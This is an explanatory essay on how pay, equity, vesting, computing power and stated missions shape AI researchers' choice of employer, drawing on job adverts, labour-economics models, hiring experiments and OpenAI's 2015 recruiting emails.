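# Pay, equity, status and mission in AI researchers' choice of employer

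## What is in a job offer from an AI lab, and who is bidding?

AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who design, train and study AI systems. Technology companies, specialist laboratories, charities and governments have competed to hire them since the mid-2010s, and they compete hardest for people who can build frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Some of these employers describe themselves as mission-driven, meaning they claim to exist for a public benefit, such as making advanced AI safe. A researcher who cares about that mission may accept less money to serve it. The mission discount is the pay they give up.

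People in the industry disagree about how many researchers would accept a job offer from an AI lab. The investor Deedy Das told the Fortune reporter Goldman for *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (2025) that "a lot more people are mercenary than they let on", but also that many of them were already too rich to be bought.

### The employers

Incumbents are large, established technology companies that hire AI researchers in addition to running their core business. The main examples are Meta and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, the lab behind the Gemini models. Incumbents pay researchers out of existing profits, and their shares trade on the stock market.

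Anthropic and OpenAI are commercial labs with a stated safety mission. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, the company has to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Employees other than the co-founders also get a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters but pays them nothing. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and now runs a large business. It tells applicants in its job adverts that it wants the upside of AI to be "widely shared".

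Incumbents also advertise missions. Google has long described its purpose as organising the world's information, and Google DeepMind aims to build AI responsibly for the benefit of humanity. An applicant could hardly tell them from the newer labs by the wording of their missions. Their legal form does differ, since Google's parent company is an ordinary corporation with no public benefit written into its charter. But a public benefit corporation's duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit leaves its directors a lot of discretion, so a recruit who joins for the mission is still mostly trusting the people in charge.

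Young start-ups make up much of the rest of the private market. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which investors valued at about $12 billion in July 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, which is named for its mission. Even with sums like these, Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026), such firms cannot give many employees the cash packages that larger rivals pay. They can offer a founding team a stake that might one day be worth billions.

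Non-profits and government bodies also hire AI researchers. METR, a non-profit, tests what AI models can do, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work inside government. Neither can offer shares, and such organisations generally pay much less than AI labs.

### The money

Salary is the simplest and most certain part of an offer, though only for as long as the job lasts. A signing bonus is a one-time payment for joining, which employers often reclaim from anyone who leaves within a year or so. Signing bonuses for ordinary technical staff are modest. Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports, for example, that Serval, a start-up trying to fill 100 engineering posts, offered new hires $30,000 and a $10,000 vacation, and paid employees $30,000 for a successful referral.

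Equity is pay in shares, or in rights to shares or profits, and it is the main reason offers are hard to compare. An incumbent usually grants restricted stock units, each of which is a promise to deliver one share on a set date. The shares are publicly traded, so the employee can look up a unit's value and sell the share soon after receiving it.

A private company may grant options instead. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, known as the strike price. If an employee holds *N* options with strike price *K* and the share is worth *S*, the gain before tax is *N* × (*S* − *K*) when *S* is above *K*, and zero otherwise. For example, 20,000 options with a strike price of $10 yield a gain of $600,000 if the share is worth $40. If the share is worth $8, they yield nothing, while 20,000 restricted stock units would still be worth $160,000. To use the options, the employee must also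 pay $200,000 up front, possibly for shares they cannot yet sell. *S* is also uncertain, because a private company's shares have no daily market price, only the price investors agreed to in the last funding round.

One employer can use several of these forms. Anthropic staff may hold options, restricted stock units, shares or a mixture, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from Aspiriant, which sells financial advice to such employees. The forms differ in how they are taxed and when the holder can sell.

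For years OpenAI gave employees an unusual form of compensation called profit participation units. These entitled the holder to a share of the company's future profits but no ownership, because OpenAI's business then sat under a non-profit and capped what investors could earn. Holders would make money only if OpenAI became profitable or an investor bought their units before then. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised to have ordinary stock, and it now offers equity in its job adverts.

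Whatever form the equity takes, employees seldom own the whole grant at once. It vests, or becomes theirs, on a schedule that traditionally lasts four years. Some schedules begin with a cliff, a period in which nothing vests. With a four-year schedule and a one-year cliff, someone who resigns after eleven months leaves with no shares, while someone who resigns after twelve keeps a quarter of the grant. A faster schedule therefore makes an offer more valuable even if the stated total is the same. Kahn and Goldman noted that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers schedules so fast that some could turn equity into cash within months.

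Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell. Employees usually sell some of theirs through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors at an agreed price. In February 2026, Anthropic was preparing a tender offer that would let some staff sell shares at a price valuing the company at $350 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The company decides when to hold such a sale and who may take part, so an applicant cannot count on one.

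A stock market listing lets staff sell more of their shares, but only gradually, because a lock-up bars staff and early investors from selling for a period afterwards. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) went through the release dates in its prospectus. On the first day, non-founder directors and officers, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares between them. Further batches of 303 to 353 million shares, including those of other holders, are released on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and releases continue for about a year. The delay matters because the price can fall in the meantime. Trading opened at $111.50, and two days later the shares closed at $88.30, so a holding worth $1.1 million at the opening had lost more than $200,000 before most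 of the locked shares could be sold. Staff at the chip maker Cerebras who held on to their shares had already fared worse, because the price fell sharply in the six months after its listing, Pau wrote in *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

Anthropic also offers a donation match, which has value only to someone who wants to give money away. An employee who donates equity to charity can have the company match the donation, up to a quarter of the employee's grant, according to the benefits list in Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*.

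### The rest of the offer

Researchers also bargain over things other than money. Computing power comes first for many of them, because they cannot test a good idea without enough chips. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes researchers who also cared about influence over what their employer builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Start-ups have few customers to serve, so they can devote most of their chips to research, but they own far fewer chips than Google or OpenAI, and the manufacturer gives priority to the biggest buyers.

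Permission to publish varies between employers and even between teams. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, an advert for work on how models function internally, lists communicating results publicly among the duties. Safe Superintelligence has disclosed almost nothing about what it is building. Titles matter too, and a start-up can make someone a co-founder, which no incumbent can do. But the role can be demanding. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in 2026, citing the role's toll on her health.

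Hours and place of work are among the easiest terms of an offer to check. Anthropic advertises flexible hours and generally asks staff to spend at least 25% of their time in an office. Some teams have stricter attendance rules. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advert, for the team that scales up the first and largest stage of training, requires five days a week in San Francisco.

### Ordinary pay in late 2026

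A few famous researchers have received offers of tens of millions of dollars or more, but those offers are a poor guide to the pay for an ordinary research post. Job adverts are better evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI print a salary range in them. Equity is additional to that salary.

Anthropic's salary ranges depend heavily on the team. In August 2026 it advertised $500,000 to $850,000 for *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), a job training models to program by rewarding good code. *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) carried the same range and calls for four years of software engineering and no degree beyond a bachelor's. *Research Scientist, Life Sciences* (2026) offered $300,000 to $320,000 that month and listed a doctorate among the preferred qualifications.

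The ranges also change quickly. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $560,000 for the interpretability post early in 2026, and $350,000 to $850,000 by about May, so comparing adverts from different months is risky. Early in the year, it also offered $315,000 to $340,000 for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The gap between that range and the August figures does not necessarily mean that safety work pays less.

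OpenAI's salaries start a little lower. Its *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), for people early in their careers, offers a flat $295,000. A post in alignment oversight pays $250,000 to $445,000, and research on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their successors, pays $295,000 to $445,000. The range for one post on a personal AI model reaches $555,000.

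Visa records give a rough check on the adverts, because American employers must state a salary when they sponsor a foreign worker. In *The highest paying AI jobs*, McMurray analysed filings since the start of 2025 and found that salaries at Anthropic averaged about $264,000, with five above $1 million in 2026. The highest salary at OpenAI was $685,000. Periodic Labs, a small start-up, paid its technical staff an average of $465,000, so young firms do not always pay lower salaries.

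Salary is the smaller part of total pay at both big labs. Anthropic's staff cost it an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, according to prospectus figures cited in Kabir (2026), *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That is about $1.28 million a year, roughly $1 million more than the average salary in the visa filings. The two figures cover different people and periods, and a few very large grants can pull up an average, but equity is the obvious explanation for most of the gap. OpenAI's London office also paid more in stock than in wages in 2025, when its 110 employees received an average of just over $1 million in wages, which may include cash bonuses, and more than $2 million in stock.

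The evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta is older and less precise. In mid-2025 Goldman put the pay of many top researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the high six or low seven figures. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told her that the companies watch one another's pay closely and that "on average it is very close", though Meta gave some people extra equity so that they would not leave for money. A second-hand report put minimum annual pay at Meta at $2 million, but only for recruits to a new 50-person team. If average pay is still that close, we can infer that an ordinary post at Google DeepMind or Meta now pays about what it would at Anthropic or OpenAI.

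### Why so few people draw the largest bids

Universities produce thousands of machine learning graduates a year, but hardly any have trained a frontier model. Industry insiders told Fortune in 2025 that fewer than 1,000 research scientists worldwide were qualified to build one. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, quotes a headhunter who estimated that about 200 people in China could lead a large training effort. These are guesses by people in the business, and headhunters benefit when talent seems scarce. But the reason they give is plausible. People learn the skill by practising on tens of thousands of chips, only a few companies own that many, and only a few people at those companies get to direct a run.

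Those people know what Chinese researchers call the recipe: how large to make the model, how to mix the data, which techniques work and which failed expensively. Much of this is not written down. A company that hires the right person can skip some of the trial and error, and the rival that loses that person loses some of its lead.

The arithmetic favours very high pay. A frontier training run can cost more than $100 million. If one researcher finds a change that cuts a $100 million computing bill by a tenth, the employer could pay that person $5 million and still save $5 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, says headhunters reason this way. It also argues that employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. On that view, employers pay a premium for whoever can relieve the current bottleneck, so the premium will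 go to other people when the bottleneck moves. Some researchers seem to expect this. They told Axios that they worry about their bargaining power once AI systems do more of the work of building new models, which is a reason to prefer money now over a promise of money later.

### Three offers compared

The offers below are invented, and the lab in the middle column is still private. In the first year, the incumbent pays $50,000 more than the mission-driven lab in cash, but $50,000 less when equity is included at its current paper value. The choice between them on pay therefore depends on what the researcher thinks unsold private shares are worth.

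| | Incumbent | Mission-driven lab | Non-profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salary | $350,000 | $400,000 | $180,000 |
| Signing bonus | $100,000 | None | None |
| Equity vesting in year one | $400,000 in listed shares, at today's price | $500,000 in private shares, at the last funding round's price | None |
| Cash in year one, if the researcher stays | $450,000 | $400,000 | $180,000 |
| Paper total for year one | $850,000 | $900,000 | $180,000 |
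| Uncertain | Share price on the vesting date | Share price, and whether and when a sale is possible | Whether donors renew the funding |
| Terms other than pay | Ample computing power; managers set the topic | Ample computing power; safety research; the lab reviews papers before release | Little computing power; free choice of topic and freedom to publish |

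## How much pay do people give up for work they believe in?

In the invented offers above, a researcher who joins the non-profit instead of the incumbent gives up $670,000 of first-year pay on paper. That figure reflects more than a mission discount. Some people would accept lower pay for the non-profit's research freedom whatever its cause, and most would want higher pay to make up for its lack of computing power. Isolating the discount would require comparing two jobs that differ only in their mission.

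Economists have measured something close to this in other occupations, mainly among data-entry workers and young scientists. Their estimates range from zero to 44% of pay.

### Compensating differences

Labour economists start from the idea that the pay needed to fill a job depends on what the rest of the job is like. If two jobs are alike except that one involves night shifts, the night job has to pay more to attract the same people. This extra pay is called a compensating differential. Similarly, an employer that offers something workers like, such as flexible hours, can fill its posts for less. A mission can have the same effect, but only on people who share it.

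People differ in how much pay they would give up, so the discount seen in the market depends on the least willing person an employer needs to hire, not on the average. Suppose ordinary employers pay $1 million and a mission-driven lab wants 50 people. If 50 researchers would each give up at least $400,000 to work there, the lab can pay $600,000. If it grows to 300 people and the 300th most willing candidate would give up only $100,000, the lab has to offer that person $900,000. Unless it can tell candidates apart and pay them differently, the first 50 get $900,000 too. The discount then shrinks to $100,000, even though the first 50 believe in the mission as much as before.

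A lab's pay can catch up with its rivals' without its staff believing in the mission any less. Anthropic's staff cost of about $1.28 million per person per year therefore doesn't show how many of its staff believe in its mission. To keep individual preferences distinct from market pay, Sauermann and Roach use two terms in *The Price of Silence*. The "required wage premium" is the extra pay one person would ask for to give up something they value, and the "compensating differential" is the pay difference the market settles on.

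Differences in ability make the market discount even harder to see. Strong candidates tend to get jobs that are better in every respect, so comparing different people does not reliably show the discount and can suggest that pleasant jobs pay more. Comparing offers made to the same person avoids this problem, because that person's ability is the same for every offer. Among the offers made to individual postdoctoral biologists, those with more room for science came with lower pay. This was also true of jobs outside universities.

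The same comparison would work for AI researchers if enough of them disclosed the offers they turned down. Comparing average pay at Anthropic and Meta is not a substitute, because the two companies may employ people of different ability. Even with data on rejected offers, a researcher who seems to accept less money at a private lab may expect its shares to triple in value.

### The motivated-worker model

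Besides being a perk that makes people willing to accept a job, a mission may affect how hard they work once they have it. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by the economists Besley and Ghatak (2005), examines this effect in public bodies and non-profits, whose staff often believe in the organisation's purpose.

In the model, a worker decides how hard to work, which sets the probability *p* that a project succeeds. The worker's disutility from effort is *p*²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer pays a bonus *b*, and the worker also gets satisfaction worth *θ* from serving a mission they share. The worker's expected gain is *p*(*b* + *θ*) − *p*²/2, which is largest when *p* = *b* + *θ*. A dollar of bonus therefore raises effort as much as a dollar's worth of satisfaction from the mission.

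The employer values success at *π* and chooses the bonus *b*. Its expected profit is *p*(*π* − *b*) = (*b* + *θ*)(*π* − *b*), which is highest when *b* = (*π* − *θ*)/2, as long as *θ* is smaller than *π*. For example, if success is worth $800,000 to the employer and the formulas measure money in millions of dollars, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of $400,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success at $400,000 for its own sake gets a bonus of $200,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. The employer's expected profit is $160,000 with the first worker and $360,000 with the second.

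Those figures assume that the worker has no better alternative, which is a poor description of a leading AI researcher. A worker who chooses the best level of effort ends up with (*b* + *θ*)²/2. Suppose a rival employer with no mission offers either worker a package worth $320,000 after the cost of effort. To match it, *b* + *θ* has to reach $800,000. The indifferent worker now needs a bonus of $800,000, the project's full value, and the motivated worker needs $400,000. Competition has raised both bonuses and widened the gap between them from *θ*/2 to *θ*. On this model, a bidding war doesn't erase the mission discount, but it can easily hide the discount because motivated workers' pay also rises.

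The value of *θ* depends on the match between a person and an employer. Someone who thinks that the best way to make AI safe is to build frontier models carefully may have a high *θ* at Anthropic and a *θ* of zero at a charity that campaigns against building them. For someone with the opposite view, these values would be reversed. Employers save on pay because people sort themselves into organisations they agree with, but Besley and Ghatak point out that an organisation full of people who like its present mission may become conservative and resist innovation. If a lab's leaders change its aims anyway, some of the staff lose the satisfaction they came for, and the lab has to pay them more or accept less effort.

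Real research jobs fit the model only loosely. A manager can rarely tell within a year whether a research project has succeeded, so few labs could pay a bonus that depends on its success. Equity rewards the success of the whole company, to which one person among thousands contributes little. A shared mission is arguably more useful to a lab than the model implies, because the lab has no precise bonus to use instead.

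### What scientists give up in order to publish

Freedom to publish partly overlaps with mission, because some scientists publish in order to contribute to society. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market, and estimated how much more a job would have to pay if it did not allow publishing. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay, while some others would not give it up for virtually any salary. Because preferences vary this much, an employer can learn very little about an individual candidate from the average.

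People who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society were willing to give up more pay to be able to publish, and those who cared more about money were willing to give up less. People who considered themselves very able and those who had trained at top institutions were also willing to give up more. The best candidates therefore seem to value publishing most, which helps an employer that can offer something other than money. But they were still more expensive to hire than the rest, even when the employer let them publish, because they would otherwise have commanded even higher pay. By the same logic, a mission-driven lab might get a star for far less than Meta would pay and still pay that star more than anyone else on its staff.

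*The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. The differences in salary measure how much pay each scientist would give up to be allowed to publish, which market wages cannot do. Some scientists wanted to publish to advance science, and others hoped it would bring better career prospects or funding for later work. A few seemed to regard publishing as a chore.

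Why someone accepts low pay matters to their employer. Sauermann and Roach warn that a person who does so to build a reputation may later demand more or leave. The same could be true of safety work. If two years of published alignment research at a mission-driven lab raise the salary Google will offer someone, then part of what looked like a sacrifice was an investment in a better-paid job. Distinguishing sacrifice from investment would require a record of the person's later career, or at least an honest answer about their plans.

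Researchers also choose between academia and industry before any lab makes them an offer. PhD students who prefer industry tend to care less about independence and publishing, and more about salary and access to resources. AI labs recruit from people willing to work in industry, so estimates for young scientists in general probably overstate how much salary lab staff would give up for the right to publish. I would not assume that such estimates also overstate what staff would give up for a lab's mission, because some people go into industry to work where the frontier models are.

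For *Matching or Clashing*, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) asked 469 scientists in Germany whether they wanted to leave academia for the private sector and whether they had a job offer there. Three and a half years later, they checked where these scientists worked. Wanting to leave was the best predictor of leaving, and those who wanted to leave were more likely to go if they had an offer. Scientists who had an offer but did not want to leave were the least likely to move, even less likely than those who had neither the wish nor an offer.

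That last result is easy to overinterpret, because companies probably approach scientists who are doing well in academia, and those scientists have good reasons to stay. Dreier and colleagues also grouped people by whether they had received an offer, not by its size, so their findings can't show what sum would have changed a settled scientist's mind. The findings do suggest that recruiters have more success with scientists who are already restless.

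### Experiments on employers' good works

People may not act as they say they would in surveys. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested actual behavior with workers who were applying for real but very small jobs and did not know they were in an experiment.

The first test took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. Burbano recruited 500 American workers and kept 434 after removing duplicates and careless responses. While they waited to hear whether they qualified for a job, most of them read a message about the company's donations to charity, and a control group did not. Everyone then marked which payments, from nothing up to 30 cents, they would accept for one minute of interpreting an image. The experimenter drew a payment at random, and only those who had said they would take that amount could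 do the job. This gives people a reason to be honest, because overstating their minimum can't raise the payment and can lose them work they would have been glad to do.

The control group wanted 15.8 cents on average and workers who received the message wanted 14.0 cents, a difference between 11% and 12%. The evidence for this difference is weak, because it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. The effect was much clearer among workers with a perfect approval record from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

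In the second test, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Some applicants read a short statement saying the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Among the 79 people who submitted usable bids, those who had read the statement asked for $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 asked by those who hadn't. This is the largest discount here and probably the least reliable. A few very high bids from people who hadn't read the statement account for part of it. After allowing for the bidders' experience and other traits, Burbano puts the gap at about $49, and at about $33 without the top and bottom 2% of bids. The statement also mentioned excellent service to customers, so the bidders may not have been responding to social responsibility alone.

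It is also unclear whether these workers accepted lower pay because they believed in a mission. After the Mechanical Turk job, Burbano asked those who had read about the donations what they made of them. Workers who took the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly had asked for almost 4 cents less than those who did not. Workers who said that the programme made them feel good had asked for only about 1 cent less, a difference that could easily be chance. These are correlations, but workers may have thought that a company that gives money away is less likely to cheat its staff, which would be a reason for even a selfish worker to accept lower pay.

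An AI lab's stated mission could work in the same way. An engineer with no strong views on AI risk might join a safety-minded lab for slightly less money because its managers seem honest and its staff seem pleasant. The lab would save money just as it would with a believer. The two employees would respond differently only if the managers turned out to be dishonest, because the engineer would no longer accept lower pay, while a believer might stay for the work.

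For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry firm and advertised jobs on Craigslist in 12 American cities. About 1,100 people asked for details, and each received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour, chosen at random. In about half of the emails, the researchers added four sentences explaining that some of the firm's clients were charities and that it charged them only what the work cost.

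| Share who applied | Ordinary email | Email with the charity message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $11 an hour | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 an hour | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four-sentence message raised applications by 24%, about three quarters of the 32% increase from an extra $4 an hour. If the effect of pay is proportional, the message was worth roughly $3 an hour, or a bit over a quarter of the lower wage. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, comparing the message's effect to that of a 36% wage increase, which would be the full $4. The message worked about as well at the higher wage as at the lower one. It also seems to have attracted faster and more accurate workers. The $3 is what the firm might have saved per hour while attracting the same number of applicants. Nobody took a pay cut, so the experiment doesn't show how much any particular applicant would have given up.

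In the second half of the experiment, the firm hired 170 people for ten days at a fixed hourly wage. On alternate days they read on their screens that the work was for a non-profit that helps disadvantaged children, and on the other days that it was for a commercial client. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that people took 24% less time on each item and 43% less time between items on the non-profit days, with almost no loss of accuracy. Effort went up while pay stayed the same, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts when *θ* rises. Because the same people saw both messages, some of the gap may come from slacking on the commercial days. It is hard to know how much of this effect would carry over to AI researchers, many of whom already work as hard as they can.

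### From data entry to AI research

A Mechanical Turk worker who accepted 12% less pay gave up less than 2 cents. The same percentage of Anthropic's average staff cost would be about $154,000 a year. People may be more willing to give up 12% when it amounts to 2 cents than when it amounts to $154,000, so I put little weight on the percentages themselves.

There are also reasons to expect a larger discount among AI researchers. Burbano's workers did the same task whichever message they saw, and the company's good works were not part of that task. Someone who studies how to keep AI systems under control works on the mission directly. Education may matter too, since AI researchers are highly educated. On Brazil's largest job platform, job-seekers on average preferred employers with good environmental, social and governance practices, and the preference was strongest among highly educated, white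 and politically liberal people.

On the other hand, a data-entry worker commits to only a few minutes or a few days of work. A researcher who turns down a rival's offer may give up the difference in pay every year for several years, and has time to notice what colleagues elsewhere are earning. Many of these researchers are also already rich, as few freelancers are.

### How savings change the price of leaving

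The investor Deedy Das thought many AI researchers were already too rich to be swayed by more money. A simple model shows how wealth could have this effect without changing what they believe.

Suppose a person's satisfaction with a job is ln(*W* + *y*) + *m*, where *W* is savings, *y* is pay, and *m* is the value of the employer's mission, which is zero at a rival that does not share that mission. With the natural logarithm, ln, each doubling of money adds the same satisfaction, so an extra $1 million adds much less satisfaction for a rich person than for a poor one.

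The person will leave for any pay above *x*, the amount at which the two jobs are equally good:

ln(*W* + *y*) + *m* = ln(*W* + *x*)

Solving for *x* gives *x* = *k*(*W* + *y*) − *W*, where *k* is e raised to the power *m*. Suppose someone with no savings earns $1 million at the mission job and would leave for anything over $2 million. Then *k* = 2 and *m* = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the same person had $20 million in savings, the mission job would leave them with $21 million. A rival would have to leave them with more than double that, $42 million, so it would have to pay more than $22 million.

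The table shows how much another employer would have to offer someone who earns $1 million to get them to leave, if their attachment to the mission is this strong and if it is much weaker.

| Savings | Strong attachment (*m* = ln 2) | Weak attachment (*m* = ln 1.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2 million | $1.1 million |
| $1 million | $3 million | $1.2 million |
| $5 million | $7 million | $1.6 million |
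| $20 million | $22 million | $3.1 million |
| $100 million | $102 million | $11.1 million |

Someone with $100 million and a weak attachment to their lab is harder to hire away than someone with $5 million and a strong one. Refusing a $10 million offer is therefore poor evidence of devotion unless we also know how much money the person already has. If that money came from the lab's own equity, its early employees will seem the most devoted even if they aren't.

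All of this assumes that *m* stays the same as wealth grows. It may fall, because a rich researcher can serve the cause in other ways, such as funding other people's safety research or starting an organisation, so a post at the lab may matter less. If *m* falls by half, the price of leaving with $20 million saved drops from $22 million to about $9.7 million. The price would stay at $2 million only if *m* fell to about a fifteenth of its original value. *m* could also rise, since people who no longer worry about money may care more about purpose. If it rose to ln 3, the price would be $43 million.

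The logarithm matters as much as *m*. If an extra dollar were worth the same to everyone, savings would make no difference and the price would be $2 million for rich and poor alike. That assumption is more plausible for people who intend to give their money away. A researcher who would donate the extra pay to safety charities would still have uses for it at $20 million. Such a researcher may believe in the mission more than a less charitable colleague does and still leave for a sum the colleague would refuse.

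The example also treats savings as money to spend in a single year. Suppose instead that the person spreads the $20 million evenly over 20 years and that both jobs last that long. Ignoring interest, the savings add $1 million a year, and a rival would have to offer $3 million a year, rather than $22 million, to hire the person away. I think this version is closer to how people plan. The one-year version also implies that someone with $20 million saved and a rival offer of $1 million would pay the mission-driven lab up to $9.5 million to work there for a year. Some rich people do work for nothing, but few would pay that much to work.

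Finally, *m* includes everything about the job except money. Good colleagues, the bother of moving house and dislike of the rival's chief executive all raise the pay a rival must offer, and an outsider who sees only that the researcher refused an offer can't separate these from belief in the mission.

### Asking AI researchers directly

A well-designed survey could separate the effect of an employer's mission on job choice from the effects of pay, computing power and other features of the job. In a choice experiment, each person sees a series of invented job offers, two at a time, and picks one from each pair. The designer varies the features independently, so that a mission doesn't always come with low pay or little computing power. Each offer would list its cash pay, its equity and how soon the holder could sell it, the available computing power, the publishing rules, the hours, and what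 the employer intends to do with the research. It would leave out the employer's name, because people already have many other beliefs about companies such as Anthropic or Meta that could affect their choices.

Burbano's results suggest that some offers should also include evidence about how the employer treats its staff, such as whether it has kept past promises on equity. This evidence should vary independently of the mission. If the mission loses its appeal once people know they will be treated fairly, then it appealed to them mostly as a sign that they could trust the employer. The survey should also ask what people expect to be doing in five years, to identify those who see mission-driven work as a step towards a better-paid job.

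Respondents would report their savings, including vested shares, within broad bands, to test the assumption that *m* doesn't change with wealth. Suppose that, among people with no savings, half prefer a mission-driven job at $1 million and half prefer an otherwise identical job at $1.3 million. That gives a typical *m* of ln 1.3, or about 0.26. If the one-year model is right and *m* is the same for the rich, people with $20 million saved should split evenly when the second job pays $7.3 million. If they also split evenly at $1.3 million, either they value the mission less or they value extra money more than the logarithm implies. Questions about planned donations would help to distinguish these explanations.

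The answers would still be hypothetical, and Burbano notes that such answers do not always match people's real choices, particularly where doing good is involved. People could easily flatter themselves in a survey about AI safety. One remedy is to ask the same people about the real offers they have had in the past two years, including the ones they refused, and check whether their hypothetical choices predict their real ones. Another is to find out where they work three years later, as Dreier and colleagues did in Germany.

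The choice of respondents would matter as much as the questions. A survey of Anthropic's current staff would miss everyone who turned the company down over pay and everyone who has since left for more money, so it would almost certainly overstate how much pay people give up. A better sample would start with researchers who have published at the main machine learning conferences, wherever they now work, and add engineers, who publish less. Frontier specialists would be the hardest group to reach, because there are few of them and their employers may forbid them to discuss their pay.

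## How did OpenAI hire researchers when Google and Facebook could pay more?

AI researchers rarely disclose the offers they refuse, but the people who started OpenAI in 2015 are an exception. Elon Musk, a co-founder who provided most of the lab's early money, later sued it, and the lawsuit made public many of the founders' emails about hiring and pay. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, along with messages that OpenAI released itself. The emails show a non-profit recruiting against much richer companies. OpenAI raised salaries the day after it launched, and in 2019 it set up a company that could offer staff something like shares.

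### The first package

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the lab to Musk in May 2015. He thought they could hire many of the 50 or so best people in the field if a non-profit owned the technology and the researchers got "startup-like compensation if it works". A non-profit has no shares to give, so in June Altman suggested paying researchers a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator's start-ups. The value of that equity would not depend on what the researchers built, which he hoped would remove some of the conflict between making money and serving the mission.

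By 22 November Greg Brockman, a co-founder who led the recruiting, was sending offer letters with a salary of $175,000. A separate letter promised 0.25% of each batch of Y Combinator start-ups that joined while the researcher was at the lab, officially as payment for advising Y Combinator. Musk had already complained that this stock made people's incentives less clear. He asked Brockman to make a cash bonus the default and let people exchange it for stock in Y Combinator or possibly SpaceX, his rocket company.

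Musk also wanted to announce $1 billion of funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. From 2016 to 2018 the lab received about $97 million in contributions, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The $1 billion figure may have reassured recruits that the lab would last, but most of that money was not available to pay them.

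On 8 December Musk drafted the opening of the launch announcement and told Altman that the whole point was to attract top talent. In the draft, he admitted that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and hoped that the best people would care more about the goal. Altman kept that sentence in his own version.

### The counteroffers of December 2015

OpenAI planned to launch during the field's main annual conference, in Montreal, where most of the people it wanted were in one place, along with their employers. Large companies made last-minute bids for the recruits, some at the conference, and the founders had to delay the announcement.

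On 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the lab. He asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman believed the mission motivated all of them, but he wanted to show them the lab would look after them over time.

Musk asked in reply whether Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, had firmly agreed to join. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified in 2026 that Sutskever would commit to leaving Google and then waver, and that he finally agreed by text message shortly before the launch. At 12.15 Altman told Musk that Sutskever had given his word. Twenty minutes later Altman reported that the recruits felt great and were saying "bring on the deepmind offers". OpenAI was announced that afternoon.

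The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000, the lowest figure in Altman's range, to $275,000. In return it asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The recruits had apparently committed before they knew about the raise, so it probably did not persuade them to join, though it may have helped to keep them. The 57% raise was also large, given that the founders believed money did not motivate these recruits.

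It is unclear how many counteroffers DeepMind made, because Altman was passing on a rumour. The emails give a figure for only one DeepMind offer, a modest $250,000 a year in total to John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding team, who thought he could easily get $300,000. OpenAI's new salary alone was within that range. The very large offers came from Facebook and from Google itself.

### What OpenAI offered instead of matching

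Wojciech Zaremba, a former intern at both Google and Facebook, said in 2016 that companies had offered him two or three times his market value. He found the sums "borderline crazy", and they pushed him further towards OpenAI because they seemed to him at least as much an attempt to stop the lab from existing as an attempt to hire him. In the simple wealth model used earlier, a higher bid always makes a person more likely to leave, but if Zaremba's account is right, it can also put a person off because of what it suggests about the bidder's motives. However, he gave this account after joining OpenAI, when he had good reason to present his choice as principled.

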